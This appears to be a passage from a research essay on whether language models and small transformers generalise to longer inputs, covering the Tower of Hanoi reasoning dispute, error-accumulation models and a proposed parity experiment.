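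Generalising to longer inputs remained an open problem in 2026. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) trains on binary sums of fewer than 20 digits and tests on 20 to 60. It notes that standard transformers still struggle without column labels. Its looped networks apply the same layers repeatedly. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) had used this approach to extend addition, parity and copying to longer inputs by taking more steps on them. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that reliably extending length by a large factor is still difficult.

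*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) addresses how long training inputs need to be. It proves that if two transformers with fixed numerical precision agree on all inputs up to a certain length, they agree at every length, because inputs of that length are long enough to reveal the full range of both networks' behaviour. In this form, the result requires agreement on every input up to the limit, and a tester can't supply all $10^{100}$ pairs of 50-digit numbers.

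*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that a model with 95% accuracy on addition hasn't learned to add at all. But a model that follows the right method and gets one digit in a thousand wrong would still get 95% of 50-digit sums right. The score alone can't show whether a model learned the wrong rule or made occasional mistakes applying the right one. The same problem arises in the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi.

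### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of $n$ disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Three lines are enough to solve it for any $n$:

1. Move the top $n-1$ disks to the spare peg, using this same method.
2. Move the largest disk to the target peg.
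3. Move the $n-1$ disks onto it, using this same method.

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution for $n$ disks has $2^n-1$ moves. That is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,048,575 for twenty.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this and three other puzzles to language models that write out their reasoning before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The models had to list every move. Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens, and each model had 25 attempts at each size. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. In typical failures, the first wrong move came at about move 40 with eight disks and within the first 100 or so moves with ten. Giving the models the recursive algorithm did not change where they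 failed. Near the point of collapse, they also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles got larger. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the test measured how much a model would write. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit allows 12 or 13 disks, and some models stopped early, writing that the list was getting too long. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that there were too few trials for firm statistics and that the collapse came well before the limit. Shojaee and colleagues replied that running out of room can't explain early wrong moves. They dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks from a revised version.

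Later experiments support parts of both accounts. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, kept each answer short by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and the model still began to fail at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found that token limits weren't the main cause of failure, because no answer in its tests was cut off.

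But some models do stop without trying. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) sorted failures on puzzles of up to 12 disks into wrong solutions and cases where the model stopped and wrote that the task was too long. These abandoned attempts made up 73% of failures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66% for DeepSeek-R1, both of which Shojaee and colleagues had tested, but only 11% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model that stops early might have failed anyway. When Igbinedion and colleagues trained another model on solutions that didn't include statements about length, such statements fell by almost half on seven-disk puzzles, but the share it solved rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%.

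Accuracy can also collapse on larger puzzles because small errors add up, even if the model's method stays the same. A model that gets each move wrong 1% of the time, independently, completes 73% of five-disk puzzles, 28% of seven-disk puzzles, 8% of eight-disk puzzles and almost none with ten disks. Shojaee and colleagues found it inconsistent that a model could fail before move 50 with 12 disks but pass move 100 with ten. At a 1% error rate, about 40% of attempts at either size would fail within 50 moves, so such cases are unsurprising.

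Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that independent errors fit real models badly, and proposed that small inaccuracies in the attention mechanism build up over the length of a task until one causes a mistake. In the simplest case of their formula, with two directions in which the model can go wrong, accuracy on a task of length $c$ is

$$1-e^{-1/(rc^2)},$$

where $r$ is the noise rate. With $r=0.0001$, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. The general formula fitted most of their eight tasks well, across three models and 200,000 prompts, although it failed completely on one. Shojaee and colleagues had found that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they removed the random choice of each token. That doesn't rule out this account, because the inaccuracies arise before the model chooses a token.

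If execution is the obstacle, checking each step should remove it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks by using a separate model call for each move. Each call received only the information needed for its own step. The system discarded badly formatted answers and kept sampling until one answer was $k$ votes ahead. If a single answer is right with probability $p$ and there is only one rival, the vote picks the right answer with probability

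$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

For $p=0.99$, a lead of three votes gives about one error per million moves. A lead of four gives about one per hundred million, which is enough to finish all 1,048,575 moves 99% of the time. However, the designers had already divided the task into steps, and ordinary software passed the position from one call to the next.

Each version of the puzzle therefore tests something different.

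| What the model receives | What it must produce | What success requires |
|---|---|---|
| The puzzle | Every move | Knowing or finding a method, and carrying it out at length |
| The puzzle and the algorithm | Every move | Carrying out a method at length |
| The puzzle | A program | Knowing a method |
| One position at a time | The next move | Carrying out a single step |
| The puzzle | A complete answer in any form | Choosing a compact form unprompted |

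Shojaee's experiment required models to list moves and Lawsen's required them to write programs, so neither tested whether a model would think of giving a rule instead of a list. A tester could find out by asking for a complete solution to the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi in any form that a computer can check. A full list of moves would take about ten million tokens, so a model with room for 64,000 would have to give a rule instead.

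Hanoi is also a weak test of whether a model has stored the answers. The standard puzzle has only one starting position for each number of disks, and the shortest solutions for every size from 1 to 12 contain 8,178 moves in total. Each move is one of six possible pairs of pegs to move from and to, so all the solutions would fit in less than three kilobytes, which a large language model could store. A correct list of moves is therefore strong evidence of careful execution but weak evidence of a general rule. Raju and Netrapalli made recitation harder by labelling the disks at random.

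Newer results are mixed. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports collapses on nine kinds of puzzle in models including GPT-5 Pro. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro found nearly optimal plans for stacking blocks and still did well when the puzzle was disguised.

### A controlled design

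The experiment below combines published methods to separate the effect of a shortage of capacity from the other influences. Its predictions are inferences from the three positions, not statements by their defenders.

One test could use a small transformer with 130,000 parameters and no earlier training. Training it on random labels measures its capacity, which would be about 100,000 bits at the rate Song and Ye found. A network of the same design then learns to answer a yes-or-no question about strings of 14 or 20 bits. A full table of answers takes 16,384 bits for the shorter strings, which fits easily, and 1,048,576 bits for the longer ones, about ten times the network's capacity. In each case, the network trains on a random half of the inputs and is tested on the other half.

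In the structured task, the answer is the parity of a hidden, randomly chosen half of the bits. The matched task uses the same inputs, but its answers are coin tosses. Some networks receive only the final answers, while others also receive the running parity after each bit, which is the helpful representation. In the matched task, an equally long sequence of useless symbols replaces the running parity.

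Going from 14 bits to 20 also supplies 64 times as many training examples, so an improvement might come from the extra data. To control for this, a second network with two million parameters, enough to store the whole 20-bit table, should train on the same examples. Any difference between the two networks then comes from their size. Size also affects how fast they learn, so both need long training runs.

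All sides can agree that a small network that succeeds on 20-bit parity isn't storing the full table of answers. They disagree about whether running out of room pushes a learner towards the rule. The test of the third position uses another agent, which has external memory and is told the correct answer after every question, including the test questions.

| Condition | If a shortage of room produces rules | If built-in preferences decide | If memory and adjustment are enough |
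|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, table fits, answers only | Stores its examples and guesses on new inputs | Succeeds only if the network already favours parity | Accuracy rises as the store fills |
| Parity, table too large, answers only | Does better than when the table fits | Does no better for lack of room | The same, but more slowly |
| Parity, table fits, steps shown | Has less reason to use the steps | Succeeds | The steps are unnecessary |
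| Parity, table too large, steps shown | Succeeds | Succeeds | The steps are unnecessary |
| Coin tosses, table fits, with or without extra symbols | Stores its examples and guesses on new inputs | The same | Accuracy rises as the store fills |
| Coin tosses, table too large, with or without extra symbols | Forgets some examples and guesses on new inputs | The same | Accuracy rises as the store fills |

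The most informative comparison is between the small and large networks on 20-bit parity. If only the small one finds the rule, a shortage of capacity helped. If both find it only when they see the steps, the representation made the difference. Both could fail without the steps just because parity is hard for transformers to discover, so the experiment should be repeated with a rule they learn more easily, such as whether most of the bits are ones.

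The coin-toss task is also a check on the experiment. No network can beat 50% on new coin tosses except by luck, so a higher score would mean that answers had leaked into the training data.

The agent with the store should eventually do as well on coin tosses as on parity, because each of the million inputs will come up again. A final stage with 60-bit strings would end that advantage, because there are about $10^{18}$ of them and almost every question would be new to the agent. Networks that learned parity from shorter strings could still succeed if the hidden bits follow a pattern that extends to the new positions, such as every second bit.

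### Confounds

A network trained from scratch can't have been exposed to the rule before, but a large language model's training data almost certainly included programs for the Tower of Hanoi. If the model writes such a program, it has a compact description of the solution, but it may not have found that description itself. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that training data also explained why Claude could make about 100 correct moves in Hanoi but only about four in a river-crossing puzzle, which is rarer online. To reduce this problem, the tester can choose the rule after training ends. If the rule is the parity of 20 hidden bits out of 40, there are about 138 billion ways to choose the bits, so the training data is unlikely to have included the chosen rule, although the model may already have learned what parity is.

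Tools cause a different problem, because a model that can run code needs to know the rule but doesn't have to carry it out, and one that can search a disk may not need to do either. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools for this reason. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) instead trained models with an external memory on small Hanoi puzzles and tested whether they could solve larger ones. Both tests are reasonable, but only the one without tools measures the model alone. An experiment that allows tools should report what the tools store and compute, and include a version without them.

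The tester has to measure execution separately so that failures of execution aren't mistaken for failures of generalisation. *BeyondBench* (2025) limits the size of each puzzle so that the answer fits the model's output limit. *LEAD* (2026) supplies the best strategy for Hanoi and distinguishes choosing a wrong move from recording the resulting position wrongly. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) gives models an outline of the solution to mathematics problems. With the outline, GPT-5.5 finished 162 of 171 attempts within its first block of reasoning, while a Claude Opus model finished 113 within its first block and 153 after eight. So when Opus fails without an outline, the cause may be difficulty carrying out a solution as well as difficulty finding one.

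High accuracy on single steps doesn't guarantee that a model will solve the whole puzzle either. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, one type of model got at least 99.75% of tokens right with 12 disks, yet its success on whole puzzles varied between training runs. If errors were independent, a model with 99.75% accuracy would have less than a one-in-10,000 chance of getting all 4,095 moves right, even if each move took only one token.

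In the parity experiment, the tester can give the network a running parity and the next bit, and measure how often it updates the parity correctly. If it does so 99.9% of the time, and these occasional errors are its only problem, it should get about 94% of 60-bit strings right. A score near 94% would mean that the rule had carried over to the longer strings, while a score near 50% would point to a failure that occasional errors can't explain.
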